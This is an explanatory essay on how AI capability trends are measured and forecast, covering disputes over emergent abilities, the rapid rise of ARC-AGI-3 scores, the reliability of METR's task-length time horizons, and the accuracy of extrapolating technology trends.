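A language model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows, but its score on a particular task may stay no better than guessing across several model sizes and then climb steeply. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

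"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" gives arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers as an example of an ability that appears suddenly with scale. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion. Another example is Word in Context, a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that the model's basic design was the cause. Google's PaLM, which had much the same design but 540 billion parameters, later did better than guessing.

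If abilities can appear suddenly at a certain scale, a larger model might acquire a dangerous one without warning. This worry combines two claims, that the change is sudden and that nobody can predict it.

### All-or-nothing scores

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that abilities often seem to appear suddenly because of how they are scored. Suppose a task takes L steps and a model gets each step right with probability p. If its errors are independent and it gets credit only for a perfect answer, its score is about p^L. On a task of 30 steps, a model with p = 0.90 scores 4% and one with p = 0.99 scores 74%, although their per-step accuracy differs by only nine percentage points.

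If the loss on each token of the answer is ℓ, then p is about e^(−ℓ) and the score is about e^(−Lℓ). The score can therefore stay near zero for a long time and then rise steeply, even while the loss falls smoothly. Short tests make the rise look even more abrupt. At p = 0.80, the true score is 0.12%, and a model with that score has a 78% chance of getting nothing right on a 200-question test.

Schaeffer and his co-authors tested whether abilities appear suddenly in GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted only perfect answers, the ability seemed to appear suddenly for answers of four or five digits. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens one would have to change, add or delete to correct them, the models improved smoothly with size. With more questions, even the smallest models gave perfect answers more often than chance.

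They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Of its 39 preferred measures, at most five showed any sign of emergence. In a list of emergent abilities compiled by hand by a member of Wei's team, over 92% of the BIG-Bench cases came from just two measures, exact match and multiple-choice grade, both of which give either full credit or none. We can't tell how strong this evidence is without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results use those two measures. If most do, most emergent abilities would show up on them whatever the cause.

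In their last test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created the appearance of emergence in image models, where nobody had reported it. Networks that compress and rebuild photographs made steadily smaller errors as they grew. When the researchers instead counted only the images with an error below a fixed cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Models that classify handwritten characters also improved smoothly when scored on one character at a time, but seemed to improve suddenly when they had to get three in a row right. These experiments show that the scoring method can produce the pattern, but not that it produced every published case, and the paper says that language models may have other abilities that really are emergent.

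Wei and colleagues had already noticed part of this problem. On six tasks, they found that loss improved even in small models whose scores were still near chance. They thought scoring could not fully explain the jumps, because they also occurred on multiple-choice tests, where a model does not have to write a long answer. But multiple-choice grading is all-or-nothing too, since a model gets credit only if it gives the correct option the highest probability. When Schaeffer's team rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities, the jumps disappeared.

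### Why the objection does not settle the matter

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think this work fully dispelled the idea of emergence. One reason is that a useful ability can still rise sharply when another measure rises smoothly. Someone who needs all 30 steps done correctly gets little from a model that succeeds 4% of the time and a lot from one that succeeds 74%. The formula mainly counters the second claim, that nobody can see the change coming, because anyone who had measured accuracy on single steps could have forecast the rise.

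Even that forecast depends on the errors being independent, and Schaeffer's team acknowledged that they are not. If a model with p = 0.90 made all its mistakes in the same tenth of the tasks, it would complete 90% of them instead of 4%.

Some thresholds also remain after a change of measure. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared scores with loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss got about the same scores whatever their size. Scores improved steadily from the start on eight sets, but on the other four they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose.

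Those four sets were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and a collection of maths word problems in English and in Chinese translation, so the shared threshold is less of a coincidence than it looks. It also applies only to loss on that mixture of text. But on the two exams, the threshold remained when the team measured the probability of the correct answer, which is a smooth quantity.

The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but Du and colleagues point out that this doesn't necessarily mean the models got better at the task. Lower Brier scores are better. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its confidence in a random option scores 1.5 on average, while a model that knows just as little but gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Some of the smooth improvement in Brier scores may therefore come from models becoming less overconfident.

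This is good evidence that scoring does not explain every case. However, Du's team found that scores climb gradually once the loss is below 2.2, so the curve bends but does not jump. A threshold in loss also does not correspond to a fixed model size, because a smaller model can reach the same loss with more training text. A LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters has beaten the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU.

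### Predicting the rise in advance

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict where scores would start to rise, using only models that were still guessing. They described the score with a simple formula:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's loss, B is the score expected from random guessing, E is the loss at which the score starts to rise, and A is how steeply it rises after that.

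They then fine-tuned the models, training them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models began to improve at a higher loss, so the ability appeared in weaker models, and training on more examples made it appear in even weaker ones. They fitted a curve to this shift and extended it back to the few examples that fit in a prompt to estimate where models would begin to improve without fine-tuning.

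On four tests, the estimates of E were within 0.1 of the true value, and often much closer. Some forecasts used models trained with only a quarter of the computing power needed for the ability to appear. An error of 0.1 can still be large, because lowering the loss from 2.13 to 2.03 takes nearly nine times the computing power by the refitted Chinchilla formula. Larger models had also already passed all four tests. The method needs examples of the ability to train on, so it cannot predict an ability that nobody has thought to test for.

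### The same model trained many times

Developers usually train a large model only once, so they cannot see how much its abilities depend on luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models 200 times at each size, changing only the random seed, which determines details such as the parameters' starting values. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with some models able to add the longer numbers and others mostly failing.

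A gradual change can look sudden when the scores of training runs fall into two clusters. Suppose successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 5%, and the chance of success rises from 20% to 40%, 60% and 80% over four model sizes. The average score then rises steadily, from 22% to 39%, 56% and 73%. But a developer who trains one model of each size will see only scores of 5% or 90%, with a leap at the first success. Another developer using the same method might see the leap at a different size.

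The clusters also appeared in a smooth measure based on loss, so the scoring did not create them. Zhao and colleagues found them in a real language model too. They took a 500-million-parameter version of Qwen2.5, replaced its last layers with random values and retrained it 80 times on text that included MMLU questions. When those questions made up 10% of the text, some runs scored near 0% and others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. If the runs formed a single cluster, such a split in their loss would occur less than once in a thousand times. However, the failed runs had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so this experiment is better evidence about following a format than about knowledge.

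The addition experiment did have a true threshold. No model with fewer than three layers could add the longer numbers, while some runs succeeded from three layers up. But most runs with three layers failed, so a single series of models would probably have made the threshold look higher than it was.

### What the fossil tests require

Gaps between model sizes can make a gradual improvement look sudden, the opposite of the Signor–Lipps effect, which makes a sudden extinction look gradual. When Schaeffer's team did its analysis, OpenAI offered four GPT-3 models, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. The table shows what would happen on a 30-step task if the error per step halved each time model size quadrupled and reached 1% at 175 billion parameters.

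| Parameters | Error per step | Score | One of the four models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 22% | 0.05% | Yes |
| 1.3 billion | 12% | 2.5% | Yes |
| 6.7 billion | 5.1% | 21% | Yes |
| 13 billion | 3.7% | 33% | No |
| 30 billion | 2.4% | 48% | No |
| 66 billion | 1.6% | 61% | No |
| 175 billion | 1.0% | 74% | Yes |

With only the four models, the score jumps from 21% to 74%. Adding the three sizes in between shows a steady climb. Some published thresholds also come from widely spaced model sizes. In Wei's data, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on MMLU, while models with 70 to 280 billion clearly did better. The change could have come anywhere between 10 and 70 billion, and it could have been gradual.

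Selection also matters. People put tasks on lists of emergent abilities because the scores jumped, just as the extinctions kept in the 1986 analysis were those that best fitted a cycle. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 measures and about 10 families of models. They estimate around a million combinations, but multiplying these figures gives 88,000, and not every task uses every measure. Even so, if random variation made one combination in a thousand look like a jump, 88,000 combinations would produce about 88 false jumps.

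To establish a threshold, researchers should also test whether a curve with a break fits better than a smooth one after a penalty for its extra constants. The formula Snell and colleagues used cannot test this because it always includes a bend, and would place one in smooth data too. They chose it to locate the start of the rise, and they mention that others had fitted task scores well with a smooth exponential curve.

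Work from 2026 has not settled the question. In January, *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) reported results consistent with a sudden transition but acknowledged that it tested too limited a range of models for a firm conclusion. In June, a theoretical paper, *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026), defined emergence relative to a threshold that the observer chooses. Suppose a model fails 80% of the time and its failure rate halves with every tenfold increase in computing power. It will reach a 50% success rate with about five times the computing power and 90% with a thousand times, so the point at which the ability "appears" depends on the success rate chosen as the threshold. In October, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness as contested.

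There is evidence that some performance curves bend as scale increases and that some skills require a minimum model size, but not that each ability appears suddenly at a fixed model size.

### From under 1% to 70% in eight months

The sharpest recent rise is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games in which players get no instructions and must work out the rules and goal by trial and error. In March 2026, people could solve every game, while the best of four leading AI models scored 0.5%, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

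Scores rose in several steps between those two dates, though someone who saw only the two dates might infer a sudden jump. Two models tested in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* still scored below 0.5%. A reposted announcement, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, reports a score of 1.5% for that model. By late July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%, Anthropic's "Fable-class" models had scored about 20%, as The Decoder reported, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) put that model at 30.2%. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

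The scoring makes the rise steeper. A model must finish each level of a game to reach the next, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, they contribute 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 of the score. If a model finishes each level it reaches with probability q, using as many actions as a skilled person, its expected score is

(q + 2q² + 3q³ + 4q⁴ + 5q⁵) / 15

| Chance of finishing each level | Expected score |
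|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 4% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 70% | 30% |
| 90% | 69% |

Steady 20-point increases in q are enough to raise the score from under 1% to almost 70%. Inefficiency also lowers the score. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that a model needing twice as many actions as a person keeps only a quarter of the credit, which would cut the last score in the table from 69% to 17%. The scores from March to November are therefore compatible with a smooth, though extremely fast, improvement on single levels.

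The setup also has a large effect on scores, even for the same model. The standard setup discards a model's private reasoning after each move. OpenAI (2026), in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, kept that reasoning and summarized old moves instead of deleting them, which raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its standard conditions make comparisons fair. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra's scores range from 17.5% on the standard setup with little reasoning to 99.9% on the adapted one.

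The contrast was even starker for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.0% by itself on a variant of one game and 97.1% with software that researchers had written to help models play. On another game, it scored 0.0% with and without the software. A score of zero can therefore mean either that a model lacks an ability or that the test conditions kept it from using one, so a sudden rise in scores at a certain scale may not mean that the ability itself appeared suddenly.

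There is some evidence of sudden change within single games. ARC Prize observed that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize also called GPT-6 Astra a "step-function change". If models master individual games suddenly but at different times, the average score over 55 games will still rise gradually.

None of this reveals a threshold in scale, because the scores follow release dates rather than model size. The models came from different companies and differed in both training and size. Later ones may also have been trained on similar games. The foundation believes this happened with its two earlier tests, partly because Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the tests' colour code in its reasoning when the prompt had not mentioned it. Systems other than large general-purpose models can also score highly. Faisal (2026) reports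 in *ARC Prize 2026* that Tufa Labs won a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using open-source software that runs offline. To find a threshold in scale, a developer would have to train closely spaced sizes of one model by the same method, several times each, and test them all under the same conditions.

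## How well is the doubling of AI task length measured?

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, tries to measure AI ability in human working time. This unit is more familiar than a benchmark score, such as 70% on a set of puzzle games, which has no obvious meaning outside those games. METR times people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a task can take people before an AI's chance of completing it falls to 50%. It calls this length the AI's 50% time horizon. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete rather than how long the AI works on them, since AIs usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

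According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the *New York Times* has compared the chart of this trend to Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and that the chart helped inspire calls to slow AI development.

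### From one task to a trend

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If two people finish in 1 hour and 4 hours, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. Each AI then gets the same instructions and attempts the task, usually six or eight times. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

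For each AI, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls. When t equals h, p is ½. Setting p to 0.8 gives the length at which the AI succeeds four times out of five:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

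METR found a 50% horizon of roughly 12 hours and a β of roughly 0.6 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. An AI with those values would have an 80% horizon of only about 1.2 hours, because (1/4)^(1/0.6) is about 0.1. With a steeper curve, where β is 1, the 80% horizon would be 3 hours.

When an AI has a 50% chance of completing tasks of a given length, it tends to pass some of them every time and fail others every time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. Across all the AIs, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of attempts at the same task had the same result every time, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Eight attempts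 at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks. METR allows for this in its error bars by resampling whole families of related tasks.

The last step is to plot the horizons against the AIs' release dates and fit a straight line to their logarithms:

log₂ h = a + m/d

Here m is the number of months since some starting date, a is a constant and d is the doubling time.

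### Three published doubling times

METR has published three doubling times, each with a different set of tasks.

| Published | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | About 170 | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026 (version 1.1) | 228, none longer than 30 hours | About 4 months | 8-fold |
| November 2026 | Longer and more open-ended tasks added | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

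The first figure covers models since 2019, and the second covers only recent ones. The new tasks probably explain little of the difference, because an estimate made before METR changed the tasks was already close to the figure for version 1.1. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days (4.4 months) in 2025.

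METR needed new tasks because those behind the original calculation mostly took people 8 hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) give the latest update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

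### Human time and geological time

The dates of extinctions are uncertain, whereas the release dates of AI models are known and the uncertain measurement is how long each task takes a person. In version 1.1, METR had no usable measured time for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. The missing times are mostly for longer tasks, which determine the horizons of the newest models. METR acknowledged in January 2026 that most of its longer tasks had no measured times.

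In a research note of March 2026, METR estimated that about 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of 4. A task that an expert puts at 8 hours could therefore easily take 2 hours or 32. Averaging several successful attempts is much more accurate. METR estimated that the average of four will usually be within a factor of about 1.6 of the true length.

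Some errors tend to go in one direction, as with the Signor–Lipps effect in fossils. METR leaves out failed attempts when it averages how long people take on a task. Suppose three people try a task, two finish in 2 and 4 hours, and the third gives up after 8. The geometric mean of the successful times is 2.8 hours. The third person would have needed more than 8 hours, so the mean for all three would be more than 4 hours, the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8. METR left failures out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. This is reasonable, but it probably makes some tasks look shorter than they are.

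Other choices make tasks look longer. METR's testers start each task with no background knowledge, so they are slower than someone who already works on the project. A 2-hour task in the set is closer to two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer. METR also thinks the best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its testers.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried these uncertainties through the whole calculation. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction by as much as people's times typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

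The doubling time is steadier because it depends only on ratios. If every task were half as long as METR thinks, every horizon would also be half as long, and the horizons would still double as often. An error that grows with task length does change the doubling time, but not by much over a long record. METR's original tasks spanned a factof about 10,000 in length, or 13.3 doublings. If the shortest lengths are right and the longest are twice the true figure, the true span is 12.3 doublings, and the true doubling time is 8% longer than the measured one.

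The same error has a much larger effect over a short period. If horizons seem to rise from 1 hour to 12 hours in a year, they have doubled 3.6 times. If the 12 hours should be 6, they have doubled only 2.6 times, and the true doubling time is 39% longer than it seemed. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, raised this concern about the apparent speed-up in 2025. The seven-month figure is therefore more reliable than the later ones, which cover less time and depend more on long tasks with estimated lengths.

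ErnestScribbler could not test for one other possible bias. If METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger testers, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional. Horizons would then have grown faster than the chart shows. Checking this would require data on who did which tasks, which ErnestScribbler has requested from METR.

### One model with several horizons

In its March note, METR also tested how much the results depend on the analysis. It had just corrected a mistake in its program, which gave steeper curves a lower score and so made all the curves too shallow. A very capable AI passes most of the tasks, so its 50% point is near the long end of the task set, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. The correction shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

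Failures on easy tasks can distort the curve in the same way. The fitting program calculates misfit from the probability the curve gave to the actual result, as is done for a language model's loss. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 50% adds 0.7, but a failure on one with a predicted rate of 99.9% adds 6.9. The program reduces such large penalties by flattening the whole curve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

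METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve, including several that are less sensitive to easy tasks. Reasonable alternatives shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and made their 80% horizons up to twice as long. METR compared the methods by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and checking how well each method predicted the missing results. The best was a simpler version of METR's own curve, with the same β for every AI.

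The choice of tasks had a larger effect on Opus 4.6. About 15% of the tasks are public, so developers could have trained on them. Using only the private tasks changed most models' 50% horizons by 5% to 10%, but it cut that of Opus 4.6 by 40%, or almost five hours. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, five public tasks in AI research. On one of them, the success rate rose from 0% for Opus 4.5 to 100% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorized them. METR thinks Opus 4.6 is especially good at this kind of work.

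Errors in estimated task length also tend to inflate the longest horizons, because the tasks with the longest estimates include many whose estimates are too high. To correct for this, METR added extra random errors to the lengths, measured how much the horizons grew, and extrapolated back to what they would be with no errors. For Opus 4.6 this reduced the horizon by 36%, but METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%.

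| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passes | About 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in task length | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task length | 5 h 20 min |

All of these lie within the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6, though the last only just does. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives that interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. It reflects uncertainty from which tasks happened to be in the set, but not from errors in task length or the choice of curve. Most of METR's alternatives lowered the horizon, while counting people's failed attempts would raise it. A reported 20% difference between two models' horizons therefore means very little.

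The 80% horizon is more disputed. Moss (2026) argues in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that METR's figures at this level are about ten times too high because they do not account for how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. METR's tests do not support so large a correction. Some of them averaged the results of tasks of similar length, hard and easy alike, and the reasonable methods differed by only a factor of about two for Opus 4.6.

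The doubling time can also depend on the definition of the horizon. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which an AI is still more reliable than METR's human testers, who also fail more often as tasks get longer. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

The difference comes from how the two curves cross. If the human curve is 72% as steep as the AI's, each doubling of the AI's 50% horizon moves the crossing point by 1/(1 − 0.72), or about 3.6 doublings, which shortens the doubling time from 6.8 months to 1.9. The comparison with people is useful, but the crossing point is very sensitive to the steepness of the human curve, which depends on the failures that METR considered unreliable.

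### A flat stretch in the scale

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of a task's length adds the same amount to its difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced the straight line relating log task length to difficulty with a spline, a curve that can bend at several points, and required only that difficulty never decrease as tasks get longer.

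The relationship between how long a task takes a person and how difficult it is for an AI was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. A 30-minute task is barely harder for an AI than a 2-minute one. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as a tenfold increase.

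Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each from the other four. Both versions of their flexible curve predicted better than the straight one on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from six AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AIs, the curves almost coincided, so the flat stretch has little effect on the latest horizons.

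The flexible analysis also gives each AI an ability score that does not depend on converting difficulty into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. The steady rise on METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability than of task length in hours.

A similar flat stretch could exist among longer tasks. If a two-week task were hardly more difficult for an AI than a two-day task, a small improvement in ability would lengthen the horizon greatly. The data from version 1.1 can't rule this out, because they include no task longer than 30 hours.

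### Does the method build in a straight line?

Some critics say that METR's scale makes ordinary progress look exponential. If a test has 20 tasks, each twice as long as the one before, and the best AI solves three more every year, the AI's score rises in a straight line, from 15% to 30% to 45%. Its time horizon, however, grows eightfold every year.

The critics are right that the exponential shape depends on measuring difficulty in human time. But the method does not guarantee that the best AI will solve three more tasks every year. If it had solved one more in the first year, none in the second and eight in the third, the horizons would not have followed a straight line on METR's chart. METR fits each AI's curve separately, and as Nguyen and Fithian point out, the fit does not use release dates, so the steady pace is a finding about the AIs.

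The upward direction is less informative, because the chart that Nguyen and Fithian reproduce shows only frontier models, meaning those that beat every earlier one, and a line through record-breakers can only go up. Choosing record-breakers also exaggerates their horizons slightly, because a model is more likely to set a record when errors raise its measured horizon. If two models have the same true horizon and independent errors of about 40%, the higher result will be about 20% too high on average. In practice the effect is smaller, because all the models attempt the same tasks and so share some errors.

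METR does not measure every model either. As of May 2026, its page listed no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and METR warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models. An evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, and METR prioritizes models it is assessing for risk. Missing models have little effect on a six-year trend, but they could noticeably change an estimate based on the last few record-setting models.

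### Running out of long tasks

A test becomes saturated when even its hardest tasks no longer separate the best AIs. METR's horizon estimates were once accurate to within a factor of about two in each direction, but its estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

By May 2026, version 1.1 had too few long tasks to measure the longest horizons reliably. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people at least 16 hours. If an AI solves three of five tasks, its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. METR added a warning to its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

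At that point, the fitted curve depends mostly on shorter tasks, and METR has to extend it into a range where it has almost no data. METR can fix this by adding longer tasks, as it did in November. Long tasks are expensive to build and even more expensive to time, because METR must pay several professionals for days of work on each one. Asking an expert to guess how long a task takes costs much less, but it brings back the problem of uncertain lengths.

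### Which tasks the trend describes

METR designs most of its tasks to be too hard for current models but possibly within reach in one or two years. It acknowledges that this could bias the results. If the designers choose long tasks that look achievable, AIs will seem to progress faster than they would on a random sample of long tasks.

Horizons also vary between kinds of work. With the same method, METR found similar horizons in mathematics but ones 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. In some areas the method hardly works. Nguyen and Fithian note that the time a task takes humans was a poor guide to AI success on questions about videos and across a broad range of tasks from ordinary jobs.

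Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most real work because they come with complete instructions and a program can grade the result. Developers can use tasks like these for reinforcement learning, so models get far more practice at them than at work that only a person can judge. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons at 80% success with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam estimates that METR's chart implies horizons for the same models that are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

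That gap is too large to ignore, but it is not a direct test of METR's measurements. Naam inferred the horizons from an index that combines scores on many other tests, so any error in that conversion affects the ratios. Some real requests may also be impossible to complete, which would lower the companies' figures. However, OpenAI's own account also suggests a gap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the more easily checked ones in METR's original set.

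In its November update, METR tried to measure some of the missing work. It asked models to design new tests of AI ability, which its researchers then scored, and to grade philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, and the models graded the arguments less well than people did. Models still improved at test design. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

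Ratings like these have no unit that can double, so nobody can yet say whether judgment is improving as fast as coding. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. The 3.6-month doubling applies to well-defined tasks whose results are easy to check, and it would be a mistake to assume the same pace for the rest of a programmer's or researcher's job.

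## How far can an AI trend be projected forward?

If the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the rate Kinniment and colleagues estimated in November 2026, it will grow tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in two. Even a perfect measurement of today's models would not show whether this growth will continue, because trends in technology can speed up, slow down or stop. Records of older technologies show how large the errors tend to be when forecasters simply extend a past trend.

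### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, started from a random walk, the null model that palaeontologists use for trends in body size, and added a drift, which is a steady push in one direction. If y(t) is the logarithm of a technology's cost in year t, then

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

where μ is the drift and n(t) is a random shock with a typical size of s. People more often fit a straight line to the logarithm of the cost, which assumes that a bad year is temporary and the cost will return to the line. In a random walk, each shock shifts every later value.

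To forecast t years ahead, Farmer and Lafond took the average yearly change over the last m years and extended it from the latest value. The expected squared error is

s² × (t + t²/m)

The first term comes from shocks that have not happened yet, and the second from error in the estimated drift. With five years of changes and a forecast five years ahead, the bracket is 5 + 25/5 = 10, so the typical error is √10, or about 3.2 times one year's shock. The forecaster also has to estimate s from the same five changes. This multiplies the expected squared error, in units of the estimated s², by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 here. The typical error is then √20, or about 4.5 times the estimated shock.

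The price of solar panels fell by about 10% a year, with yearly shocks of about 0.15 on the logarithmic scale. A forecaster with five years of data would expect a fall of 39% over the next five years, but the forecast would typically be off by a factor of 1.6 in either direction. If the price turned out to be 1.6 times the forecast, it would be almost unchanged after five years.

Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies, including transistors, chemicals and household appliances. From each past date, they forecast up to 20 years ahead using only the previous five yearly changes, making 6,391 forecasts in all. The errors grew as they forecast further ahead, much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because shocks in neighbouring years tended to go the same way. The formula matched the errors well once they allowed for this autocorrelation,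 though they had chosen its strength to fit those errors. Longer histories, up to at least 16 years, gave better forecasts. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, progress was usually slightly slower than predicted.

This record looks somewhat better than it should, because Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not improved significantly over their full history, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop.

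They also found that faster-improving technologies had larger shocks, which makes AI harder to forecast. But when progress is fast, it is easier to predict when AI will reach a given level than what level it will reach by a given date. Suppose an AI's time horizon has random shocks of 30% every half-year (an invented figure) and a forecaster has two and a half years of data. A forecast of the horizon two and a half years ahead will typically be wrong by a factor of 2.3. If the horizon doubles every four months, that error equals only about five months of progress.

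Progress can be forecast from one of its causes instead of from the date. Wright's law, for instance, predicts a product's cost from how many units companies have made. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared Wright's law with forecasts based on time and found it only slightly more accurate. When one method made a large error, the other usually made a similar error in the same direction. Forecasting AI from the growth of computing power may therefore offer little protection against the surprises that upset a simple trend.

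### Trends that companies aim for

Moore's law lasted partly because companies tried to keep it going. From the 1990s, chip makers published shared roadmaps with target dates for each new generation, and their suppliers planned around them. A company that expected its rivals to stay on schedule had a strong reason to spend whatever it took to keep up. Such a trend can be steadier than a random walk, because falling behind prompts more effort. But the trend then depends on how long companies are willing to pay, which a chart of past progress does not show.

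Something similar may be happening with AI benchmarks. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) suggests that indexes of AI ability may tend to form straight lines because designers make new tests in response to new models, and developers train models in response to tests.

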